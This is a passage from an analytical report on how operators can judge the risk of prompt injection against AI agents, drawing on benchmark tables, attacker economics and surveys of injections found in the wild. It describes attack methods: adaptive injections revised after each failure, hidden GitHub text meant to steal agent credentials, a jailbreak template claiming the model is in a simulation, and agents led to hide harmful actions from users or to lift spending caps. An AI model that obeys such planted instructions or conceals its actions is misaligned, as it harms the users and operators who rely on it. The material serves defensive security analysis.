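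This result did much to make adaptive testing the standard. Anthropic cites it when warning that fixed lists of attacks can give a false sense of security. But it doesn't show that searching for a successful attack takes little computing power. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

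*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models acting as browser agents. Its benchmark consists mostly of injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites. The researchers tested seven agents on a sample of 1,024 tasks, each with a web page, a user's request and an attacker's goal. The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, other models revised it in response to what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded. Two columns split the adapted attacks by goal (changing the answer the user receives, or changing the state of an application, such as its files or messages), and the last column combines them.

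| Agent | Original injection | Adapted, goal in the answer | Adapted, goal in application state | Adapted, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
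| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

On the original injections, all seven agents would pass Willison's 99% or come within a few points of it. Those scores are also a poor guide to which agent to buy. An operator who looked only at the first column would choose Kimi K2 over Sonnet 5, even though adaptive attackers defeated Kimi K2 three times as often.

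Retries alone don't explain the jump for Kimi K2. Repeating an attack that works 0.59% of the time would succeed within 64 attempts on at most about 32% of tasks, but the adapted attacks succeeded on 95%. If Sonnet 5 failed at random on 2.05% of attempts at every task, as assistant A would, 64 attempts should have succeeded on about 73% of tasks even without revisions. The attacker succeeded on only 31%, so unless the revisions made the attacks worse, Sonnet 5's failures must be concentrated in particular tasks, like those of assistant B.

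The agents also tend to be vulnerable on the same tasks. The attacker succeeded against all seven on 284 tasks, even though it attacked each agent separately. If its successes against different agents had been independent, the number would have been about 127.

Against every agent, attacks that had to change application state succeeded less often than other attacks, and the gap was widest for the two most robust agents. HiddenLayer's benchmark showed the same pattern without an adaptive attacker. For an operator mainly worried about unauthorized actions, the 7.90% success rate of these attacks against Sonnet 5 is more relevant than the 30.66% figure, but it is still far too high for an agent that can send money.

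An attacker can also search hard and find nothing. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant's prompt prohibited it from disclosing credentials or running commands because of something in an email. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports 6,000 attempts and no leak, which Willison found surprising. Irarrázaval's own account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, reports 4,000 attempts and also no leak.

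The contest probably made the attackers' job harder than usual. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant started skipping emails because they looked like more injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, the assistant noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. A single malicious email in an ordinary inbox wouldn't raise that suspicion. Even so, 2,000 people looked for a failure and didn't find one, so the prediction that an attacker will find a failure can be wrong.

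Flaws in published work can also go unnoticed for years. Anderson and Needham describe two protocols whose flaws took 12 and 17 years to find. Needham co-designed the second.

### How much the tests favour the attacker

Anthropic has responded to results like these by saying that real attackers usually can't practise on their target as test attackers do. BrowseSafe++ does give the attacker this advantage. The researchers reset the agent and its surroundings to the same starting point before each attempt, and after each failure a second model analysed the agent's run to work out why the attempt had failed.

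The reply is strongest for a private, custom-built agent. Suppose a company's internal assistant reads invoices from suppliers. An outside attacker can't see its system prompt or tools, and may never learn whether an attempt came close to working. Sixty-four malformed invoices from the same supplier would also attract attention.

Detecting repeated attempts gives much weaker protection when anyone can buy the product. An attacker can install the same browser extension or coding agent as the victim, practise on their own account, and target the victim only once they have an attack that works. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V3.1 or Kimi K2, they can practise on their own hardware, where the developer can't see them. Some attacks will still fail because the victim's files and settings differ from the attacker's, but the attacker will already have done most of the searching where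 nobody could detect it.

Keeping a defence secret may also protect less than one would hope. One of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, called MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. Their attack succeeded 95% of the time when they used knowledge of how MELON worked, and 76% of the time without it. Even without that knowledge, the attacker could try repeatedly and see the results, so the test doesn't show how well secrecy protects against an attacker who gets no feedback.

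Anthropic's own figures give some support to its reply. The attacks in Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark had already worked on other models, so the benchmark approximates an attacker who practised elsewhere. A single attempt succeeded only 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 but 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so how well an attack transfers depends heavily on the target model.

Letting outsiders attack the finished model would give more direct evidence. Anthropic did this for earlier models through a live bug bounty, which pays people for the failures they find, but the one for Opus 5 was still being set up when the system card came out in July. Until such results exist, it is a reasonable guess that real attackers will succeed less often than the test attackers. An operator with a private, unusual deployment can rely on that guess more than one who sells the same agent to thousands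 of customers.

### Whether a failure can be reused

The bank card flaw was so costly because criminals could reuse it. The man who discovered it taught the trick to other criminals. The fraud led to at least two trials, and the bad publicity forced the bank to move to fully online processing.

Reusing an attack can be even easier with AI agents, because one injection on a public web page or in a shared document gives the attacker an attempt on every agent that reads it. Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't need to target specific users or systems. This weakens the reply that real attackers don't know their target, since an attacker who publishes a page doesn't need to know it.

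Attacks do become less effective over time, however. Most of the original injections in BrowseSafe++ came from live websites and were presumably real attacks, yet they succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks against any of the seven agents. Reuse therefore matters least for operators who have a unique setup or change models often. It also matters less when failures are random, as with assistant A, because the attacker has to start over for each success.

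An operator can try to prevent reuse by blocking an attack after it first succeeds. This is harder than fixing SQL injection, where correcting the programmer's mistake closes the hole completely. After one prompt injection is blocked, similar ones can still work, and training on known attacks doesn't reliably stop new ones. Nasr and colleagues examined three defences that relied on such training, and adaptive attacks got past all of them.

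Teaching a model to recognize attacks isn't enough either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models both as detectors, which only had to say whether a page contained an injection, and as agents working on a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged the same injection in the detection test. A separate detector that blocks the page would have stopped those attacks, but it would also block some harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model at detection, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector that the researchers trained wrongly flagged 1% to 7%, but a clever attacker can adapt to a detector too.

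### Whether one success is enough

If an agent leaks a password, refusing the attacker's next 10,000 requests doesn't undo the leak. The same is true of a large payment that the bank can't reverse. In these cases, resisting 99% of attacks isn't enough if someone is willing to search for one that works.

One successful attack on a chatbot that can only talk often achieves very little. *The Economist*, quoted in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025), described the swearing DPD bot as "annoying rather than costly". One success is also not enough if a person checks the result before anything happens. A customer who persuades a sales bot to offer a car for $1 still needs an employee to approve the sale. That protection depends on how carefully the employee checks, and someone who approves 200 requests a day may not read the next one very closely.

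Some attackers need many successes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues frequently saw injections on live websites that they call "preference overrides", which try to change what an agent favours. A headphone seller might plant one to make shopping assistants recommend its product. Swaying one assistant might sell one pair, so the seller's profit is proportional to the share of assistants that comply. The average failure rate is again the right measure in this case, and cutting it from 10% to 1% removes nine-tenths of the harm. However, the average must be measured on the injections sellers are using now, because a seller whose text stops working can rewrite it.

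## Who attacks and what they stand to gain

How long an attacker keeps trying depends mostly on what they want and how much money and effort it takes to get it. A headphone seller who plants text for AI shopping assistants to read will stop if doing so costs more than the extra sales bring in, but someone who wants a rival's product designs may keep trying for months. An operator can describe an attacker by four properties: the gain from a success, skill, access to the model, and exposure to punishment. The table uses these properties to describe five attackers an operator might face.

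| Attacker | Gain | Skill | Access | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bored customer | A laugh and a screenshot | Low | The chat window | Almost none |
| Refund fraudster | Tens or hundreds of dollars each time | Low to moderate | The chat window and a customer account | Moderate, since the retailer has a name and address |
| Criminal who plants text on many web pages | Small sums from many victims | Moderate, or copied from someone else | Any page an agent might open | Low |
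| Spy after one company | Designs or plans, perhaps worth millions | High | Emails, shared files, suppliers' documents | Low if a government protects them |
| Employee | Anything from a colleague's salary to the whole payroll | Low, but knows the system | Internal documents and the agent itself | High |

An operator should look at the failure rate that matches the attacker's access. The customer and the fraudster type into the chat, so the rate for direct attacks applies to them. The criminal and the spy have to place text where an agent will read it, so the rate for indirect attacks applies, which for GPT-6 Luna is about twenty times higher. An employee can use either route and knows what the agent reads and which instructions it would treat as normal, which an outsider has to guess. However, the document the employee tampers with may have their name on it.

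Some attackers don't fit neatly into any row. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a small game bot on the chat service Discord whose owner let a coding agent build features that players asked for. One player's request for a new command included a hidden instruction to award the player a million points whenever anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review. The points were worthless outside the game and the attack was in plain English, but the player could get a backdoor written into someone else's software, which is better access than most fraudsters have.

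### The profit condition

An attacker who wants money should go ahead only if:

chance of success × gain > total cost

The expected gain and the cost both cover the whole effort, because each extra attempt adds to the chance of success and to the cost. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) states the same condition for online crime in general. It includes costs that people usually leave out, such as the work of finding a suitable victim and of turning a stolen password or file into money.

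Suppose a fraudster thinks an evening spent arguing with a support bot has a 30% chance of producing a $60 refund. The expected refund is $18. If they put the cost of their time and the risk of a closed account at $20, they won't bother.

Dividing both sides by the gain shows that an attack stops being profitable when its chance of success falls below total cost ÷ gain. For the refund, that threshold is $20 ÷ $60, or a third. If a payroll file is worth $200,000 to a criminal and the attack costs $1,000 in total, the threshold is 0.5%. A model reliable enough to deter the refund fraudster could therefore still be far too unreliable to deter the payroll thief.

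Criminals who don't expect to profit won't look for the 1% of attacks that work, which limits Willison's argument that an attacker will find them. But criminals can misjudge their chances, so an operator may still face attacks that lose the attacker money.

The condition is of little use for assessing attackers who don't need a profit. Chris Bakke, who got the Chevrolet dealership's bot to offer him a car for $1, seems to have wanted only the joke. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives older examples, such as the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program that the paper attributes to curiosity, and the hackers who in 1996 changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Security researchers attack systems for publications, bounties or customers, and states attack them for intelligence.

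The formula could still apply if a laugh or a military secret counted as a gain, but an operator can't put a number on either. These attackers also skip a costly last step, since, as Herley points out, a criminal who steals a password still has to turn it into money, while someone who wants to embarrass a celebrity is finished once they have access. An operator can't deter such people by making attacks unprofitable, so the attacks have to fail or cost more than the attacker can spend.

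### Why most weaknesses go unexploited

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though most have several weak links in their security. The usual view, that a system is only as strong as its weakest link and that an attacker will find that link, predicts far more victims than there are.

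They answer that an attacker who targets a whole population has to make money on average across everyone they attack, so a trick that works on one victim can lose money when tried on everybody. For example, some people use their dog's name as a bank password, and anyone who learned the name could open the account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost much more than the few accounts it opened would be worth.

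Herley's later paper shows why it is hard for attackers to get round this by attacking only worthwhile targets. To pick those targets out, an attacker needs some visible sign that is more common among them than among the rest. If *d* is the share of targets that are worthwhile and *T* is the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even, the sign must be at least *T/d* times as common. If one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and one attack in 20 has to succeed, that is 500 times. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades of data to work with.

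Getting the money out is harder still. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't recall. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers. Herley thinks the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does, which would explain anecdotal reports that stolen bank credentials sell for fractions of a cent per dollar in the account.

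If this is right, many AI agents with exploitable weaknesses will never be exploited. A plumbing firm's invoice assistant might obey a planted instruction every time, but a criminal would have to find out that it exists, work out what it can do, and have somewhere to send the money.

### Whether cheap tailoring changes this

When Florêncio and Herley wrote, learning about a victim took a person's time. A language model can look up the name of a victim's dog for very little money. Carlini and colleagues argue that this removes an old trade-off, in which attackers could either put a lot of effort into one rich target or send the same crude message to millions.

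The researchers tested part of this on the Enron emails, half a million messages from 150 employees of the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the older tool, so it was the better choice for a thief only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. A model also found signs that an executive was having an affair, which a thief could use for blackmail. Some of the attacks were still too expensive to run widely at 2025 prices, but the researchers expected prices to fall.

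Suppose one company in 10,000 has an invoice-reading agent that would obey a planted instruction to pay out $5,000. An attacker who targets companies at random gains 50 cents per company on average. If researching each company and writing a convincing invoice costs $20 of someone's time, the attacker loses an average of $19.50 per company. To break even, they would have to find a group of companies in which the weakness is 40 times as common. If a language model does the same work for 10 cents, the attacker makes an average of 40 cents per company without having to choose targets.

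That calculation assumes the attacker keeps the whole $5,000. If money mules and reversed payments leave them with only 1% of it, a success brings in $50. The average gain then falls to half a cent per company, so the attack loses money even at 10 cents a try.

When attackers can tailor attacks cheaply, targets are no longer protected by being too small or too unusual to bother with, but turning a successful attack into money is still difficult. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of AI trading agents, posting a false news item costs the attacker less than a cent, and each agent that reads a bullish one places orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. None of that money goes to the attacker, who would need capital and a brokerage account of their own to profit from the orders.

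Some gains are easier to turn into money, and an operator should worry more about those. Blackmail material and access tokens, for example, don't require a money mule, a person who moves stolen funds for a thief. An access token is a string of characters that lets software log in to another system, so the thief can use it directly.

Evidence about what criminals have done with AI so far is mixed. *The Sutton effect*, a column about a workshop on the economics of information security, reports that Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas found that "vibe coding", in which AI writes software from a plain description, had made little difference to the cybercrime business. It also mentions language models built for scams and deepfakes that rent for as little as $30 a month. More recently, Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reported that criminals had used autonomous AI tools to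 take the details of 185,000 payment cards in seconds. This suggests that attacks in general are getting cheaper, but it isn't evidence about prompt injection, and the thieves would still have had to turn the card details into money.

### What people have found in the wild

The public web is the easiest place to look for real prompt injections. In April 2026 Google published a survey based on Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, used the company's Gemini model to sort the results, and checked the remaining ones by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or attempts to keep AI away. One sent visiting agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the data-theft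 prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a low base.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern. It confirmed 15,387 injections, 12,075 of them from the 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses it processed, or about 10 per million. Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract data. More than half told the model to produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers, and most of those were aimed at programs that copy websites in bulk. About four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections came from the site's own operator. The person planting text on a web page is therefore typically a site owner who dislikes bots, and only rarely the criminal in the table.

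Both surveys searched for known phrases, so they would have missed anything worded unusually. They also had no access to private email or shared documents, where a spy would be more likely to plant instructions.

Injections are much more common where attackers might profit from them. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés, roughly a thousand times the rate on the web, although the two rates were measured differently. This is unsurprising given the profit condition, because a job is worth a lot, a line of white text takes almost no effort to add, and an applicant who would otherwise have been rejected has little to lose.

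Nakibly and Babo studied GitHub, where many software projects keep their code and discuss bugs. Anyone with an account can file a bug report, and AI agents now read many of these reports, sometimes while holding credentials for the project. The researchers scanned 142.7 million reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. The most common goal, in 19 of the 43, was to steal the agent's secrets.

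Some of these attackers had researched their targets. Nineteen of the attacks were on projects belonging to six large technology organizations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine named tools or output fields of the agent they targeted, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's configuration. Herley argued in an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that attackers who put effort into individual victims need those victims' value to be visible and concentrated in a few places. Well-known software projects that publish how their agents work fit that description closely.

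In August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that professional criminals were also developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents.

There is much less evidence of losses. The web and GitHub surveys count planted text and don't measure what anyone lost to it. Both teams also tested whether the text would work. Khodayari and colleagues found that models complied at most 8% of the time, and that smaller models reading plain text were the most vulnerable. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models that were given fake tools. Four never obeyed, but GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed eight of the attacks at least in part, and it is the sort of small, fast model that a project might choose to read every incoming bug report. How often such attacks have cost victims money is unknown, partly because a company that loses money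 this way has little reason to announce it and may not know what happened.

### Demonstrations by researchers

Many of the best-known examples of agent hijacking come from researchers. One is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes sending €0.02 to a customer of the Dutch bank Bunq with an injection in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the banking app. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed users' own policies to lift spending caps. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four such demonstrations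 in about ten days. In one, a rival browser extension used six lines of code to fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail.

These demonstrations show that an attack can succeed, and sometimes how little one attempt costs. They don't show that an attack would make money, because the researchers never had to find a profitable victim or collect the proceeds. The two-cent transfer was worthwhile for Vissers and Van hamme's firm, Blue41, even though no money was stolen, because the firm sells protection for AI agents.

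It isn't always possible to tell researchers from criminals in real attacks. Six of the 43 GitHub attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran, and several of the targets pay bounties for reported flaws. The typical attacking account was nearly three years old, which is unusual for a criminal's throwaway account. Nakibly and Babo still counted these cases as attacks, because the services can receive real secrets and the victim can't tell the difference.

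### What motivated people can do

The surveys mostly cover people who weren't trying very hard. The best evidence on people who were comes from Gray Swan's public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week round in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered office tools, coding and computer use. In 32 of them, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and also gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. For instance, an attacker had to get an assistant that was sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

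The participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

The $40,000 prize pool came to about $86 per participant. Some presumably took part for fun or reputation, but this is still a small reward for an average of nearly 600 attempts each. A criminal trying to steal a payroll file would have much more reason to persist.

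People can also copy a successful attack without the skill that went into it, and it may work in other scenarios and on other models. One participant wrote a template that told the model it was inside a simulation, with a fake control panel for changing the rules. With small changes to the wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who beats a strong model can therefore expect to beat many weaker ones.

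The success rates probably overstate what an outsider could do to a real company. Participants saw the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models are also at least a generation old, and newer ones such as Opus 5 resist these attacks much better. How much effort a few hundred people will put in for a modest prize should remain a useful finding for longer than the success rates.

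### Why a quiet past is weak evidence

A deployment can become profitable to attack without any change in the model, so even if an agent has run for a year without an attack because nobody was interested, attackers may become interested later.

Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $50 and has run for a year without being attacked. An attack costs $100 and has a 5% chance of working, so it returns at most $2.50 on average and no sensible criminal tries it. The operator then lets the agent pay suppliers up to $5,000. The same attack can now return $250 on average, which is more than it costs. The year without attacks was good evidence that the agent would rarely be attacked while it could only issue refunds, but it is almost no evidence about how often the agent will be attacked now that it can pay suppliers.

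Google gives a similar explanation for the small number of attacks so far. Injections used to be difficult, and the systems they compromised often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably, so there was little to gain. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more capable and criminals automate their own work. Agents are also getting closer to handling money. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who said agents were taking actions independently of users' instructions.

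Better models reduce what attackers stand to gain. The attempt-level success rate of attacks in coding fell by a factor of twelve from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. If the operator's next model brought the same improvement, the $5,000 attack would be worth about $21 and would no longer be profitable. Raising the payment limit to $50,000 would make it profitable again. Attacks also won't necessarily become more common, and Nakibly and Babo saw no clear trend in attacks on GitHub over the four months for which they had complete data.

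One target can also face a much higher rate of attack than the average. In those four months, about one in 3 million new bug reports and proposed changes was an attack. Google's Gemini CLI project, whose agents sort incoming reports, received four attacks between March and August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's reports and proposed changes in a single sequence, and the last of the four attacks was number 28,901, so at least one item in about 7,200 was an attack. That is roughly 400 times the general rate. A project that switched on a similar agent and became equally well known would be wrong to plan for one attack in 3 million, even if it had never been attacked.

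## How many attempts an attacker gets and what each one costs

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds isn't enough to judge a deployment. The operator also needs to know how many attempts the attacker will get, which depends largely on how much time and money each new attempt takes and how likely it is to get the attacker caught.

The simplest case is a model that fails with the same chance, *p*, on every attempt, whatever happened before. One attempt then fails to get through with chance 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts in a row all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore:

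success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of getting through at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 99.3% in 500.

The average number of attempts needed, *A*, follows from a short argument. The attacker always makes one attempt, and with chance 1 − *p* is then back at the start. So *A* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*A*, which gives *A* = 1/*p*. If each attempt costs *c*:

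expected cost of a first success = *c*/*p*

An attacker who pays *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p* spends an average of *c*/*p* per successful attack. At 10 cents an attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $10. An operator can double this cost by halving *p* or doubling *c*. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar aim for Gemini, saying that no model is completely immune and that it wants to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex".

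In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the $40,000 in prizes came to about 15 cents per attempt. Participants needed about 31 attempts per success, so the organizers paid less than $5 for each success. At the same rate, a success against Claude Opus 4.5, which failed on 0.5% of attempts, would cost about $29. A criminal might want more than 15 cents per attempt, which would raise these costs.

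### Where the formula goes wrong

Anthropic published success rates on Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark for both one attempt and 15, which makes it possible to check the first formula.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts, predicted | Within 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

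The prediction is too high every time. For Opus 5, rounding could account for much of the gap, since 0.2% could mean anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the lower figure gives a prediction of 2.2%. Rounding can't explain Sol's gap of almost 18 points.

The error can be larger with more attempts. In Anthropic's coding test, 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success within 200 attempts in all 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 23.

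The formula fails because some scenarios are much weaker than others. If an attack on Sol worked 15.5% of the time in one of every five scenarios and never in the rest, the average would be 3.1%, as measured. Fifteen attempts would break nearly all the weak scenarios and none of the strong ones, for a total of about 18%, close to the measured 20.0%. Extra attempts on a weak scenario add little because an earlier one has probably worked already.

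In this example, an attacker could break at most 20% of scenarios, even with a thousand attempts. That limit comes from assuming that the other 80% are unbreakable, which the benchmark can't establish.

### A model with uneven weakness

Feng, Liu and colleagues allow for every degree of weakness between those extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, call their method SABER. It gives each target its own chance of failing on any attempt, and assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many targets have a chance very close to zero. For a large number of attempts *N*:

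success within *N* attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The part in square brackets doesn't change as the attacker makes more attempts, so *N*^(−α) determines how fast the risk grows. When every target is equally weak, each additional attempt breaks the same fraction of the targets that remain unbroken. In SABER, the attacker has to multiply the number of attempts by a fixed factor to break the same fraction again. With α at 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the remaining targets unbroken.

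An evaluator can use this to predict the result of a large attack from a small one. If *n* attempts have been enough to measure a success rate and estimate α, then:

success within *N* attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success within *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Setting α to 0.146 and β to 4.55 reproduces both of GPT-5.6 Sol's figures, 3.1% at one attempt and 20.0% at 15. The prediction for 150 attempts is then 1 − 0.80 × (15/150)^0.146, or about 43%. (The paper's correction for small numbers of attempts lowers it to 41%.) If every scenario were equally weak, the rate would be 99%, and in the example with two kinds of scenario it would be 20%. The 43% and 20% predictions come from statistical models that both roughly fit the published figures, yet they differ by a factor of two after only ten times as many attempts. A rate measured at 15 attempts is therefore weak evidence for an operator who expects thousands.

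Feng and colleagues used SABER to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per target. The average error was 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction says 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. However, they fitted SABER to jailbreaks, and prompt injections may follow a different curve.

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. The same could happen with two models, so the one that better resists a single attempt may be the worse choice against a persistent attacker.

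Under SABER, an attacker should lower their estimate of success after each failure. After *n* failures, the chance that the next attempt works is α/(α + β + *n*). With the values for Sol, it falls from 3.1% on the first attempt to 0.7% after 15 failures and to less than 0.1% after 150. Because the chance falls in this way, *c*/*p* underestimates the cost of breaking one particular target. If α is below 1, as Feng and colleagues often found, the average number of attempts needed is infinite, because a few extremely resistant targets dominate the average. An attacker who doesn't care which target they break should switch targets after repeated failures.

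### Attackers who improve as they go

SABER assumes that the hundredth attempt on a target is no better than the first. That is reasonable for an attacker who resends variations of the same text, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be better.

By autumn 2026, prompt injection looked nearly solved on some benchmarks. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test it published. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks reused from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether a stronger attacker would succeed more often.

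The test has 100 scenarios, each with a task for the agent and an unrelated action that the attacker wants. In one, the user is booking a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record someone's blood pressure and heart rate. The attacker's goals are deliberately harmless. A model that generally follows strangers' instructions might still refuse to delete a user's files because deleting files is dangerous. Harmless goals remove that reason to refuse, so the test comes closer to measuring adherence to the hierarchy itself.

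The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had 320 queries per scenario between them. The researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. The table shows how often each model resisted when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study, ran the attack.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, 150 queries | Scenarios resisted, full budget |
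|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Argon was by far the most robust, but it lost 13 of its 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 within 320. If all the scenarios had been equally weak and the attacker hadn't improved, 13 losses by query 150 would imply about 26 by query 320, or fewer if some scenarios were weaker than others. The later queries therefore seem to have been more productive than the earlier ones, although with so few scenarios some of the difference could be chance. A SABER forecast based on the first 150 queries would have predicted too few losses.

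Argon's resistance also depended heavily on the attacking model. Against three weaker Gemini models, it resisted in 100% of scenarios at 150 queries (a separate analysis in the paper gives 99.1% for one of them). Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each succeeded in about 3% of scenarios. So *p* depends on the attacker as well as the defended model, and it can rise when someone releases a better attacker, even if the operator changes nothing.

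An attacker could also carry lessons from one target to the next, so later targets could take much less work than the first. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 35% of scenarios at 150 queries when Argon had no stored strategies and couldn't save new ones. It resisted in only 5% when Argon could add each successful strategy to a shared store.

Kurakin and colleagues ran one smaller test with the outside defences on. A GLM-5.3 attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 queries for each scenario. The scenarios and the attacker differed from those in the larger test, so the result doesn't show how much the defences helped.

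### Which prizes a higher cost protects

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the dollar cost of successful attacks. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on strong injections generated by another AI model, and compared it with the same model under an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign. An automated attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 agent tasks.

The researchers' averages include only successful searches. The table's last column is a rough estimate that also includes failed searches, assuming each used all 800 attempts at the same average price per attempt.

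| Model under attack | Tasks broken | Mean cost of a successful search | Median | Cost per success, including failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | $0.88 | $0.43 | about $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | $5.92 | $2.56 | about $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | $34.90 | $13.20 | about $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | $8.64 | $1.44 | about $340 |

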